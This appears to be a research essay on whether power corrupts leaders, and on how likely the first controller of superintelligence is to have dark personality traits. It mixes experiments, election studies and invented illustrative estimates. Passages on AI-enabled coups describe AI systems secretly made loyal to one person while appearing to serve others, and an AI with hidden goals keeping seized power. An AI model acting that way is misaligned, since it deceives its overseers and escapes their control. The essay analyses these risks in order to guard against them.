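| Four, including the very selfish one | 59% | 78% |

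The most powerful leaders were thus twice as likely as the least powerful to enrich themselves at the group's expense. But the experiment varied more than power. A leader with three followers could gain 50 points by taking 20 from each, instead of 60 from one person, so he could feel he was hurting each of them less. Bendahan and his co-authors acknowledge this, and compare it to a ruler who robs the treasury at a small cost to each taxpayer. The fourth option also tripled the possible gain, so someone who would refuse to cheat for 50 points but agree for 150 would behave worse in that condition without having changed.

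The second experiment followed 168 leaders through 15 decisions. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said what a responsible leader should do. Only 3% chose the selfish option, and the researchers told everyone the result. All the leaders made their first five decisions with one follower and three options. For the next five, 72 of them had two more followers, and for the last five they could also choose a very selfish option. The other 96 kept one follower and the same three options throughout.

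Most leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option beforehand still took a selfish option at least once in the last ten decisions. The share was 81% among leaders whose power grew and 53% among those whose power stayed the same. The second figure suggests that even a little unchecked power is enough to make many people break their own rules.

Among leaders whose power grew, the estimated probability of being selfish in all five decisions of a stage rose from 20% to 25% when the extra followers arrived, though this rise could be due to chance. It then rose to 39% when the very selfish option became available. Among the other leaders, it stayed at about 14%. Most of the increase therefore came when leaders could gain more, which fits the view that power exposes what people were already willing to do.

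Power may also change how leaders think. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) likewise varied the number of followers and options leaders had in *Does power corrupt the mind?* They found that leaders with more followers reasoned about moral issues in a less principled way. Having more to gain can't easily explain that result.

### Does good character protect people?

Several weeks before the second experiment, Bendahan and his co-authors had measured the students' honesty with the HEXACO questionnaire. Honest leaders made fewer selfish decisions at the start. But honesty did not reduce the effect of extra power, and their decisions grew more selfish about as quickly as other leaders' did. Low honesty is associated with all three dark traits, so this result counts against the idea that power corrupts only people who were fairly dark to begin with. Still, 168 leaders are too few to rule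 out a modest protective effect.

The effect of power on the growth of selfish decisions was more than twice as large in leaders with high salivary testosterone as in those with low levels (1.91 against 0.81 on the model's scale, comparing leaders one standard deviation above and below average). But the researchers did not assign testosterone levels at random. Men had over five times as much as women, and although the researchers adjusted for sex, something else that goes with testosterone could be responsible for the difference.

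Mead et al., the research behind the University of Melbourne's claim that power inflates narcissism, also found that power raised the exploitative, entitled part of narcissism among people with high testosterone. This is unusually direct evidence that power can change a dark-trait score, and not just behaviour. However, it comes from a laboratory session, and the effect may fade within hours.

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, found that character can even reverse the effect of power. They measured moral identity, which is how important being moral is to a person's self-image. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, feeling powerful was associated with more selfishness among people with a weak moral identity and less among people with a strong one. If that is right, a conscientious official may become more generous in office because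 he no longer has to please a selfish boss.

This is hard to reconcile with the honesty result. Honesty and moral identity are different traits, and someone who seldom lies may not think of himself as especially moral. Bendahan's leaders also actually controlled money, whereas participants in the laboratory experiment by DeCelles and her co-authors wrote about a time when they had felt powerful. The survey of working adults avoided that problem, but it can't show that feeling powerful came first. This evidence doesn't prove that moral identity is a safeguard.

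### Remembering power is not having it

Much psychological research on power relies on a short writing exercise. Researchers ask some participants to describe a time when they had power over someone, and others to describe a time when someone had power over them, or an ordinary day. The exercise is cheap and takes a few minutes, but it makes the study's topic fairly obvious, so participants may behave as they think powerful people should.

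In a 2006 experiment, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to draw a capital E on their foreheads after a writing exercise. Those who had written about having power were more likely to draw it so that it looked right to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them. The researchers concluded that power makes people worse at taking another person's point of view.

Other researchers have struggled to replicate this finding. According to FORRT's replication database page *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, a large multi-laboratory project found no evidence of the effect. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, tried to replicate it in person and online in America and Britain. Only the online American sample showed a difference in the predicted direction, and the combined odds ratio was .85 (interval .55 to 1.33),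 where 1 means no effect.

Replications of other studies have also failed. One study reported that people became substantially better at golf and darts after thinking about power, but *Direct and conceptual replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* found little or no such effect. FORRT's *From Power to Inaction* records another failed replication, of a claim about how power affects people with mixed feelings.

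Galinsky and several colleagues who use the method replied that it works better when people find it easy to remember having power (Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, 2017). Someone who struggles to recall an example may feel powerless instead. This explanation is plausible, but researchers can use it to excuse any failure unless they measure how easily people recalled the memories and state their predictions in advance.

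Even results that other researchers can repeat are also hard to interpret when a study has no neutral group. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed 399 studies and found that 64% compared high power with low power without a neutral group. If powerful participants in such a study are ruder than powerless ones, the difference could arise because power makes people ruder or because powerlessness makes them more polite. Yet in more than half of these studies, the researchers attributed the result to high power. Only 17% of all the studies had high-power, low-power and neutral groups.

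The same weaknesses may affect many of the samples that Sabey and her co-authors pooled in support of the approach-inhibition theory. Sturm and Antonakis (2014), in *Interpersonal Power*, conclude that power often makes people feel entitled but does not always make them behave badly, and that individual traits may determine whether it does. Melissa Williams, a psychologist at Emory University, names personality, individualism, values and desire for power as the main traits that can influence whether leaders behave ethically (Nautilus, *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self*). Far fewer researchers have run experiments with real money and real followers, which provide better evidence than asking people to remember having power.

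### Leaders chosen by vote or by lot

Real leaders have usually won a contest, and this may affect how they behave afterwards. In 2015 researchers in rural Burkina Faso compared elected leaders with leaders chosen by lot. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Effect of Local Elections on Embezzlement in Burkina Faso* describes 472 groups of five villagers, each with a leader who received 10,000 CFA francs (about $20) and could keep it or share it with the group. Half the groups elected their leader after ten minutes of discussion, and the other half drew lots. In half the groups of each type, the members knew how much money the leader had.

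Before anyone had power, the researchers asked people how much of their own money they would give up for the group. The people who were later elected were more generous than those who later won the lottery, so ten minutes of conversation was enough for the villagers to pick slightly more generous leaders. But elected leaders stole less than lottery winners only when the other group members knew the amount. When the amount was secret, the election made no significant difference to how much leaders took, although group members trusted elected leaders more and underestimated the theft by about 20%.

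This result suggests that monitoring leaders mattered more than choosing good ones. It also goes against the view that voters are drawn to selfish people. However, villagers who will share the money have more reason to look for generosity than voters in a national election who want a combative leader.

Elections may also make leaders feel that they owe something to the people who chose them. In an experiment by Drazen and Ozbay, elected leaders took more account of others' interests than appointed ones did, and the researchers suggest reciprocity as an explanation. A hereditary ruler may feel no such debt, and a general who seized power may feel it only towards his officers, if at all.

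### Narrow winners and narrow losers

Very close elections come near to assigning seats in parliament at random, which researchers cannot do themselves. Candidates who win by 20 points probably differ from those who lose by 20 in charm, money and connections, but these differences shrink as the margin does. When a few votes decide a race, rain on polling day could have changed the result, so the narrow losers show roughly how the narrow winners would have turned out without the office.

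Researchers plot a later outcome, such as wealth, against each candidate's margin of victory or defeat and look for a jump where losing turns into winning. Bastos, who uses this method to study mayors' wealth, explains that it requires winning to be as good as random among candidates who narrowly won or lost. Researchers can't learn from this comparison why the candidates ran. It also measures the effect of winning relative to losing, so if defeat makes people bitter, office will seem to improve people more than it does.

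In *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians*, Enemark and colleagues (2016) recruited Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or lost an election to play games that measure reciprocity, the habit of returning what others do for you. In a typical game of this kind, one player sends money to another, the researcher multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to send back. Holding office made politicians more reciprocal.

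This increase in reciprocity isn't what one would expect if power simply made people ignore others. But reciprocity can serve good or bad ends. A councillor who returns favours may keep his promises to voters, and he may also reward the contractor who paid for his campaign. Enemark and his colleagues note that bribery, lobbying and bargaining over laws all depend on reciprocity. Politicians may have learned in office that their work depends on favours, which is a change in behaviour but hardly a sign of growing callousness.

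Politicians' incomes offer further, indirect evidence on whether office corrupts. In *On the Returns to Holding Political Office*, Berg (2020) compared Swedish local candidates from 1991 to 2006 who narrowly won a seat with candidates of the same party who narrowly missed one. Winning had no effect on their incomes in the short or long run. Taxable income would not reveal every bribe, and Swedish councillors have few favours to sell and are closely watched, but the result suggests that office need not enrich people where institutions are strong.

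What is missing is a study that combines this design with ratings of dark traits from before and after the election.

### New managers

Eva Asselmann, Elke Holst and Jule Specht used a long-term German household survey to follow 2,683 people as they became leaders and compare them with more than 33,000 who did not. Years before their promotion, the future leaders were more outgoing, emotionally stable, conscientious and willing to take risks than the others. They became still more outgoing and willing to take risks as the promotion approached. Afterwards they became less outgoing, less willing to take risks and less conscientious, while their self-esteem rose.

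Most of the gap between leaders and other people therefore existed before the leaders took the job, as we would expect from selection. The later fall in risk-taking contradicts the idea that power makes people bolder. The drop in conscientiousness and the rise in self-esteem fit the view that power corrupts a little better, but tiredness and pride in a new job could also explain them.

In another long-term analysis, Wen-Dong Li and colleagues (2021) found that new leaders became slightly more conscientious, apparently because of the demands of the job. Both studies measured ordinary personality traits, not the dark triad. Promotion is also not random, so someone whose life is going well may change for the same reasons they were promoted.

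### From a council seat to absolute power

Like absolute rulers, the laboratory leaders had followers who could neither refuse nor retaliate. But their power lasted only for a laboratory session and earned them less than $100 each. They had no flatterers, no rivals plotting against them and no fear of prison if they stepped down. Councillors and managers hold power for years and live with its pressures, but voters, courts and bosses can stop them. Long tenure and a lack of restraint together make a dictator dangerous, and none of these studies covers leaders with both.

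The laboratory could exaggerate how easily power corrupts, because a student may treat the experiment as a game and take money he would never take from people he knew. It could also understate this, because 15 decisions leave no time for a leader to get used to cruelty or start believing the praise. The rise from 39% to 78% can't be extended to a ruler with millions of followers, since nobody knows whether the effect keeps growing or levels off.

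The safest lesson to carry over seems to be that people in power behave better when others can stop them. In Burkina Faso, elections curbed theft only when others could see the money. *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members’ Decision-Making Behavior* found something similar among people who had lied to gain control of a sum of money. They offered others less than honest winners did, but offered more when the other person could veto the split and leave both with nothing, a check that a ruler for life does not face.

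### Do selection and office multiply each other?

If dishonest people respond more strongly to losing a veto, selecting them and freeing them from restraint does more harm than the sum of the two effects. The testosterone results and those of DeCelles and her co-authors also suggest that the effect of power depends on the person. The honesty result is evidence against this, because honest and dishonest leaders got worse at about the same rate. On present evidence, the effects of selection and reduced restraint at least add up, and their combined effect may be larger than the sum.

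How much this matters depends on the kind of abuse. Suppose 20% of ordinary rulers would steal from the treasury, compared with 60% of those very high in dark traits. If a lottery chose the rulers and 2.3% of them were very high in dark traits, about 21% of all rulers would steal. If competition raised that share to 7%, about 23% would steal. In both cases, most of the thieves would be ordinary people tempted by the job.

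If one in 1,000 ordinary rulers would order a massacre, compared with one in 20 dark rulers, the same rise in the dark share would double the rate of massacres, from about 2 to more than 4 per 1,000 rulers. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever dark rulers are rare and ordinary people seldom commit the crime even when nobody can stop them. Better selection would then greatly reduce atrocities but have little effect on everyday corruption.

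## Who would first control superintelligence

Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, could give whoever controls it more power than any ruler has held. The first to control it might be a company founder, a president, a general or a small committee. Nobody has held that position yet, so any estimate of their character must rely on research on managers, politicians and dictators.

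### How a malevolent controller could do lasting harm

Even the worst dictatorships have so far ended or softened. Hitler's lasted twelve years, and Stalin's successors began releasing prisoners within weeks of his death. Althaus and Baumann worry that a malevolent person with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did, could do permanent harm. They imagine Hitler or Stalin with an AI that reliably follows his orders and a way to avoid death by copying his mind into a computer. If he were a sadist, nobody would be left to restrain him. Althaus and Baumann would call his permanent rule an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived, because it would rule out any better future.

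A malevolent person could also do great damage before anyone had full control. Althaus and Baumann think such a person leading an AI project would be more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions, which makes it more likely that the AI pursues goals nobody intended. He would probably also be more likely to threaten others and refuse to compromise, and an AI built to serve him might behave the same way.

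The evidence for much of this is indirect. Althaus and Baumann cite a study in which American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force, but it also depends on judging presidents from a distance. They call the evidence that malevolent leaders cause wars, extremism and totalitarian rule "fairly weak" and are only somewhat confident in it. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, says in *Risks from malevolent actors* that it is unclear how large this problem is compared with others, and that there has been very little work on it.

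### What would have to go wrong

Buhler (2023), in *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe*, sets out the conditions more exactly. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Buhler's catastrophe requires that humanity builds AGI and that some AGI comes to value punishment, conflict, destruction, death or harm for its own sake. That could happen in several ways:

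- Someone who already has such values runs a laboratory that builds its own AGI, and no other AGI overpowers it straight away. The laboratory might win the race honestly, or it might steal or buy what it needs from the leading one.
- Such a person gets authorised control of the leading laboratory's AGI, as a key employee or as an official with the power to coerce the laboratory.
- Such a person breaks in from outside and corrupts the AGI beyond repair.
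- Someone with milder ill will gives his values to an AGI, and they turn into something worse. This might happen through an error in training, or because the AGI acts on what it works out he would want after long reflection.
- Someone with milder ill will reverses the goals of an AGI that others built to promote human welfare.

Buhler does not put probabilities on these paths. Each path is less likely because it has several requirements, but any one path would be enough.

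Buhler's definition is much narrower than the dark triad, since narcissists and Machiavellians need not want anyone to suffer. Sadists and very vengeful people fit it better. So even if politics and business favour narcissists, few of the people they favour may meet the definition. But a controller could do lasting harm without valuing harm. A narcissist might make his rule permanent because he thinks nobody else is fit to govern, and this could be the kind of permanent dictatorship that Althaus and Baumann fear.

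### Why sole control would be worse than an ordinary dictatorship

A dictator needs many people to obey him. In August 1991 hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. A ruler whose AI systems could guard prisons, run ministries and fly drones would not have to rely on people who might refuse.

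Dictators also have rivals. A general may depose them, or a foreign army may invade, as the Allies invaded Germany. The first person to control superintelligence might face no rival of comparable strength, especially if AI that improves AI lets one project pull far ahead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's stock-market filing as showing that such self-improvement is the core of its business plan and that it expects to lose to its competitors without it. But if several companies reach superintelligence within weeks of each other, perhaps none of them will get a decisive lead.

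Finally, dictators die, and their heirs are often milder or weaker. A controller might live far longer through advanced medicine, or leave an AI to enforce his wishes after his death. This difference is the most speculative, but it would matter most. Groups tend to tire of narcissists as they get to know them, but a permanent ruler's subjects might be unable to do anything about it.

### Founding or running a leading company

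A company that builds superintelligence may be the first to control it, at least for a while. The most relevant research is on ordinary careers. In Anderson's study, disagreeable students had no clear advantage in gaining power 14 years later, and narcissism's correlation with becoming a leader was about .16 at most. These results suggest weak or moderate selection for dark-triad traits.

Founders differ from the managers in these studies because nobody promotes them. They need investors, who may decide after a few meetings, and narcissists make their best impression on people who have just met them. Founders also need excellent researchers, who can work elsewhere if they dislike the boss. That ought to put bullies at a disadvantage, but the disadvantage will shrink once AI does most of the research.

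A founder's ability to become a sole controller depends partly on who holds the votes. Mark Zuckerberg alone has long held a majority of them at Meta. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how Anthropic divides control among more people. Its seven co-founders jointly own a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. If most of them can't agree how to use it, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The special share disappears if the number of remaining founders stays below three for 90 days. A separate trust, whose share gives it no financial stake, elects a majority of the board, though Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

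No single Anthropic founder can control the company by votes alone. At OpenAI, a non-profit controls the business. But these rules work only while people obey them. In a crisis, control may fall to whoever can give the AI instructions it will follow, who could be a chief executive or an engineer with the right passwords.

### The 2017 emails about an "AGI dictatorship"

The people building AI have worried for years that one person could end up controlling it. In September 2017, OpenAI's leaders were negotiating over a new company that could raise billions of dollars. Co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman emailed fellow co-founders Elon Musk and Sam Altman. In the email, which OpenAI (2024) later published, they told Musk that the planned structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want that, but the negotiations had convinced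 them that control was extremely important to him.

Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to "make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, might create such a dictatorship. Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, so they thought it was a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

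They had doubts about Altman too. They did not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that they had failed to press the question of control because they were thinking about their own financial returns.

Musk ended the talks nine minutes later. Altman replied that he still liked the non-profit structure. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk, reported two days later that Altman had lost a lot of trust with Sutskever and Brockman. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes the episode as a power struggle that led to Altman becoming chief executive.

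In an email a week earlier, Musk had written that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly. He proposed a board that might grow to 16 members, on which he would have about a quarter of the influence. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) says that he wanted full control because he had suffered from lacking it before, and that he surprised the others when discussing succession by mentioning his children controlling AGI. OpenAI was in a legal fight with Musk at the time of publication and chose which documents to publish. A jury rejected his lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but that verdict doesn't establish what anyone privately wanted in 2017. Musk had some reason to be wary as well, since Brockman's notes from that November include the line "the true answer is that we want him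 out".

These documents are good evidence that the founders took the danger seriously and did not trust one another with it, but not that any of them has a dark personality. A kind person who feared that a rival would become a dictator would have a good reason to want control, and a power-hungry person could give the same reason.

One disagreement in the emails is also relevant to whether staff can restrain a founder. Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They answered that the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. If they were right, researchers have the most influence over their bosses early, when the danger still seems remote.

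### Holding office when the technology arrives

A government might take over a leading project or order a company to hand over its systems. In July 2017 OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman sketched a path that began with a non-profit, continued with a company and ended in a "government project", with two question marks for the date.

If the leaders of a democracy are the first to control superintelligence, the research on candidates and presidents applies, but its findings are mixed. Experts rated American presidents well above the public in narcissism, and Nai found that candidates with higher psychopathy ratings won more votes, but German candidates with higher dark-trait scores did not win more often. Moderate selection for dark traits is a reasonable guess. Selection could be stronger in an autocracy. *What is malevolence?* suggests that some environments, such as the North Korean leadership,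 may select so strongly for malevolence that its frequency in the general population barely matters. It gives no figures, and the expert ratings of strongmen are too unreliable to provide any.

Who first controls superintelligence would also depend on when it arrives. The president at the time will have won an election years earlier, probably on the economy or immigration, and if superintelligence arrived two years later, an opponent might control it instead. This luck doesn't favour dark traits, but whoever is president will still have the traits that helped them win.

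The approach of superintelligence might also change which leaders people choose. *What is malevolence?* predicts that the period before it will be unusually unstable, and cites research suggesting that ambition and ruthlessness are more useful to politicians in chaotic times. If voters see AI as a weapon in a contest with a foreign power, they may want a more dominant leader. In surveys, thinking about war increased people's preference for dominant leaders, though the effect was small among Ukrainians during an actual war.

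### Seizing power with AI's help

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. A head of government might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him instead of the law. Someone inside a company might secretly make AI systems loyal to himself while they appear to serve other people, and those systems might pass this loyalty on to the next generation of AI they help build. Or a few people might keep exclusive access to an AI so good at hacking, strategy and weapons design that nobody else could resist them.

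Selection for dark traits is probably strongest in coups, because a decent person who could stage one will usually choose not to. Indian students who cheated at dice preferred government jobs, where they may have had more to gain from dishonesty. A chance to take over a country might attract a much more extreme group. Still, some plotters would be frightened or idealistic people who believed someone worse was about to seize power.

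AI could also remove the main disadvantage of a disagreeable personality in Anderson's study, the loss of other people's goodwill. A traditional plotter needs officers who trust him with their lives. With an army of obedient machines, someone could seize power even if no officer would follow him.

A thief or spy might also be the first to control superintelligence, by stealing a leading company's AI. Anyone who does this has shown that he will break rules, but a spy may be a dutiful official working for a government. In that case, his superiors' traits would matter more than his own.

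### Being chosen by others

A board, a parliament or an alliance of countries might appoint someone to control superintelligence, much as the American army put General Leslie Groves in charge of building the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Unlike voters choosing a president, those making the appointment could spend months checking one candidate's record.

Selection might then have little effect on dark traits, or even favour kinder people. The villagers in Burkina Faso picked slightly more generous leaders after ten minutes of conversation. But bosses often rate Machiavellians no worse than anyone else, while subordinates report abuse. A board that asked only a candidate's former bosses could easily miss the problem.

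Good intentions are hard to judge as well. *What is malevolence?* warns about "communal narcissists", who see themselves as exceptionally caring and want others to admire them for it. Such a person may sincerely believe that only he can save the world and that he is entitled to crush anyone in his way. A job protecting humanity from dangerous AI would suit him very well, and his devotion to the cause might persuade a board to trust him.

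Anthropic's trust is an early example of giving some control to outsiders. Four of its five seats were filled in October 2026, and its members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and a Harvard physicist. All four have long public records. The trustees share the power to choose directors, but they do not run the AI.

### A rough estimate

The earlier arithmetic can turn these guesses into a range if we assume that "highly malevolent" means scoring more than two standard deviations above average on the relevant dark trait, as 2.3% of people do, and that the first controller has risen as far as only one person in a million does. *What is malevolence?* uses a similar figure, reporting that about 3% of people who take an online test of D, the proposed core of the dark traits, give answers that would be concerning in someone with influence over transformative AI. The share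 of highly malevolent people, the correlations and the degree of exclusiveness are all assumptions, and nobody has measured any of them for this position.

| Selection for dark traits | Assumed correlation with rising | Chance of a controller above two standard deviations | Chance of a controller above three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against them | −.10 | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| None | 0 | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| Weak | .05 | 4% | 0.3% |
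| Moderate | .16 | 11% | 1.3% |
| Strong | .30 | 29% | 6% |

The weak correlation is close to Anderson's result for disagreeableness, and the moderate one is the pooled correlation between narcissism and becoming a leader. The strong one is a guess at what a lawless struggle for power might produce. If we treated the controller as the single most successful of eight billion people, instead of one in a million, the estimate under the moderate correlation would rise only from 11% to about 16%. Of all the inputs, we know least about the strength of selection.

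The answer also depends on which trait makes a controller dangerous. If it is sadism, the moderate figure is probably too high. Suppose sadism does not itself help people rise but correlates at .3 with narcissism, which does. Sadism's correlation with rising would then be about .05 (.3 × narcissism's .16), and the chance of a highly sadistic controller would be 4%.

Nobody knows which route the first controller will take, so the estimate should combine the possible routes. In this example, both the probabilities of the routes and the correlations are invented.

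| Route | Assumed chance of this route | Assumed correlation | Chance that the controller is highly malevolent | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a leading company | 50% | .05 | 4% | 2.0 points |
| Holding high office | 30% | .16 | 11% | 3.3 points |
| Seizing power with AI | 10% | .30 | 29% | 2.9 points |
| Being chosen by others | 10% | 0 | 2.3% | 0.2 points |

The total is about 8%, three to four times the share in the public. A third of it comes from seizures of power, even though they have only a one-in-ten chance in the example. If selection for company leaders were moderate instead of weak, the total would be about 12%. Readers can substitute their own probabilities for the routes, but getting the total far below 2% is difficult without assuming that something actively keeps such people out.

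These figures are for one person in sole control. If seven people shared control, and each had an independent 11% chance of being highly malevolent, there would be only a 0.4% chance that at least four of them were. But there would be a 56% chance that at least one was, and that person might try to get rid of the others. The chances are also unlikely to be independent, because people who found a company together choose one another.

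### Reasons to doubt the estimate

The plausible candidates are the leaders of the most advanced AI companies and of the governments that could take those companies over, perhaps a few dozen people in all. A bell curve doesn't describe such a small, unusual group well. *What is malevolence?* accepts that assessing the individuals directly would tell us more about what to do, but relies on population figures partly because discussing particular people has political and social drawbacks. Judging them from a distance would also be prone to the errors and partisanship that affect ratings of presidents. Population figures are a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about the candidates, but good evidence about the individuals should replace them.

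Technical talent and luck also affect who gains control. The winner may be whoever hired the right researchers, bought enough computer chips or believed in AI ten years before others did, and none of these has an obvious link with callousness. The more these factors decide the outcome, the closer the correlation between callousness and winning comes to zero, and the closer the controller comes to an ordinary member of the public. But they can't reduce the chance of a highly callous controller below the public's rate of 2.3% unless talented people tend to be kinder.

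Ideology may matter more than personality. A gentle, sincere fanatic with superintelligence could force a terrible idea on everyone forever, and a test for dark traits would not catch him. Althaus and Baumann agree that ideology and institutions largely shape history, but they point out that people with dark traits are more drawn to extremism and political violence, so the two dangers overlap. They also cite a 2005 study by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken of national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. Economic growth tended to change after these deaths in autocracies, but not noticeably in democracies. Because the timing of such deaths is close to random, this is fairly strong evidence that individual rulers matter when little restrains them. It doesn't show whether the effect came from their personalities, beliefs or competence.

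A would-be dictator might also lose control to the AI itself. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong, one commenter argues that someone who attempts such a coup has to trust AI systems to seize power for him, and can't easily have people check those systems at the same time. If the AI has hidden goals, it could keep the power for itself. The plotter's character would then have little effect on how the AI ruled, but a reckless and overconfident person would be more likely to take that risk.

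Someone with ordinary traits could still become a bad controller. In Bendahan's experiment, honest students who gained power became more selfish within a single session, about as quickly as the others. A permanent controller would have decades to get used to power, and AI advisers trained to please him could flatter him more skilfully than any human adviser. Nobody knows how many decent people would stay decent under those conditions. If most would not, choosing a controller of good character would give much less protection than the table suggests.

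## Can dark personalities be kept out of control?

A society could try to keep people with dark traits out of high office by testing candidates or by choosing leaders partly by lot. It could also divide power, so that no leader can do much without other people's agreement. Testing and selection by lot mainly affect who gets power, while dividing power also limits how much office corrupts people who were decent when they took it.

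### Tests that nobody can fake

Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop measures of malevolence that are hard to manipulate and can be used to screen heads of government and chief executives. They worry most about callous, grandiose people with good self-control, who tend to go undiagnosed because they have no reason to see a therapist and rarely commit the sort of crime that ends in a conviction.

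Many people suspected Hitler and Stalin early on, but Althaus and Baumann argue that a trusted test could still have helped by turning private doubts into common knowledge. Without one, they say, others can dismiss a suspicion as slander, and voicing it may be dangerous. But people sometimes know of the danger and don't act on it, as when Stalin's colleagues read Lenin's warning about him and kept him in his post.

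Self-report questionnaires are the easiest measures to fake. Walker and MacCann (2024), in *Faking good and bad on self-reports versus informant-reports of Dark Triad personality*, randomly told some of 834 psychology students to answer honestly and others to answer as if applying for a job they really wanted. The second group scored .85 standard deviations lower than the first on the Dirty Dozen's psychopathy items. Walker, Double and colleagues (2022), in *How much can people fake on the dark triad*, pooled earlier experiments and found a smaller drop in psychopathy scores, of .40.

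A drop of .85 standard deviations would seriously weaken a fairly good test. Suppose a questionnaire catches 80% of highly psychopathic people and wrongly flags 10% of the rest when everyone answers honestly. If scores follow bell curves and only the psychopathic people fake their answers, the questionnaire would catch about half of them.

People also don't hide every dark trait. In Dolan (2026), *People hide psychopathy but highlight narcissism when trying to look good*, 104 Serbians answered personality questions once honestly and once as if applying for a job. As applicants, they scored lower on psychopathy and sadism, higher on narcissism, and the same on Machiavellianism. An employer who rejected people with high narcissism scores might therefore turn away ordinary applicants who had guessed that he wanted confidence.

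Test designers can make people choose between statements that sound equally flattering. *Can Forced-Choice Response Format Reduce Faking of Socially Aversive Personality Traits?* applied this format to dark traits. A clever candidate may still work out which choice the employer prefers.

### Asking other people, and watching what candidates do

Friends will lie for a candidate. In Walker and MacCann's experiment, half of the students rated an imagined friend instead of themselves. When the friend wanted the job, they lowered his callousness score by .86 standard deviations, while students rating themselves lowered their own by .30. When the friend wanted to avoid the job, they made him look worse by up to 3.7 standard deviations, so an enemy could presumably make a candidate look bad just as easily.

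A board would learn more by asking many former subordinates whom the candidate did not pick, because any one friend or enemy would then matter less. These subordinates would need a firm promise of anonymity. In *B-Scan 360 Long Form*, Babiak and Mathieu (2025) tested a questionnaire that people fill in about a supervisor, colleague or employee. It covers 15 psychopathic features, and its results resemble those of other psychopathy measures, but Babiak and Mathieu say its validity needs more research. A board would mainly want to know whether high scorers go on to abuse their power.

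Behaviour may be more revealing. In an experiment in *How to prevent leadership hubris*, by Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, researchers tripled any money that students received from a partner, and the students then chose whether to share what they had or keep it all. Some students later led small groups, and the leaders who had chosen to keep everything had about ten times the odds of enriching themselves at their group's expense. However, keeping everything earned them only about two dollars more than sharing, so a candidate for president who knew that people were watching would readily share.

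Althaus and Baumann also suggest brain scans, which might show that someone feels pleasure, or no distress, at the sight of suffering. They have not looked into this closely and think it would need a lot of scientific progress. Researchers would have to calibrate the test on known cases, mostly people with a diagnosis or a criminal record, whose brains may differ from those of the disciplined people it is meant to find. Using it would also mean judging people by their brains rather than their actions.

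### What a positive result means

When a trait is rare, even a good test can wrongly flag more people than it correctly identifies. Suppose 2% of candidates have a dangerous trait, and a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 candidates, 20 have the trait and the test flags 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the other 980. Only 16 of the 114 people it flags, about 14%, have the trait.

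Yet only four of the 886 people who pass have it, or less than 0.5%, so the test removes most of the danger. Whether that justifies wrongly flagging 98 people depends on what happens to those it flags. Someone quietly passed over for one extraordinarily powerful job can take another, but someone whom a newspaper calls malevolent may also lose friends and work, probably for no good reason.

A positive result from the same test is more reliable where the trait is more common. If 11% of the finalists for a post had it, as under moderate selection for a controller of superintelligence, about half of those flagged would have it. A second test would also help, provided it made different mistakes from the first, which would not be true of two interviewers who had heard the same rumour. If 2% of candidates had the trait, as before, about 57% of those flagged by two independent tests of this quality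 would have it, but requiring both tests to flag a candidate would miss 36% of the people who have it.

American security agencies have faced this problem with lie detectors. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) warns that agencies may have to stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal employees for a better chance of catching one threat. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) advises the government not to rely on polygraphs to screen employees. Polygraphs distinguish lies from truth at rates well above chance when investigators ask about a specific event, such as a crime, but a test for malevolence would have no such event to ask about.

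Screening tests would wrongly exclude some people with disabilities. Althaus and Baumann note that autistic people tend to have less of certain kinds of empathy but are no more malevolent than others, so an empathy test could exclude them by mistake. The law may also prohibit some tests. In 2005 an American appeals court ruled that Rent-A-Center had broken disability law by using a psychiatric questionnaire to decide promotions. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that it may be unfair to judge people by traits they can't change, though employers already select for intelligence. Judging candidates by their documented treatment of other people would avoid much of this problem.

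### Who would test the powerful?

A board can insist on testing an outside candidate for chief executive, but a founder who controls the votes can refuse. Babiak and his co-authors say researchers know little about corporate psychopathy largely because companies rarely cooperate, even with studies that put nobody's job at risk.

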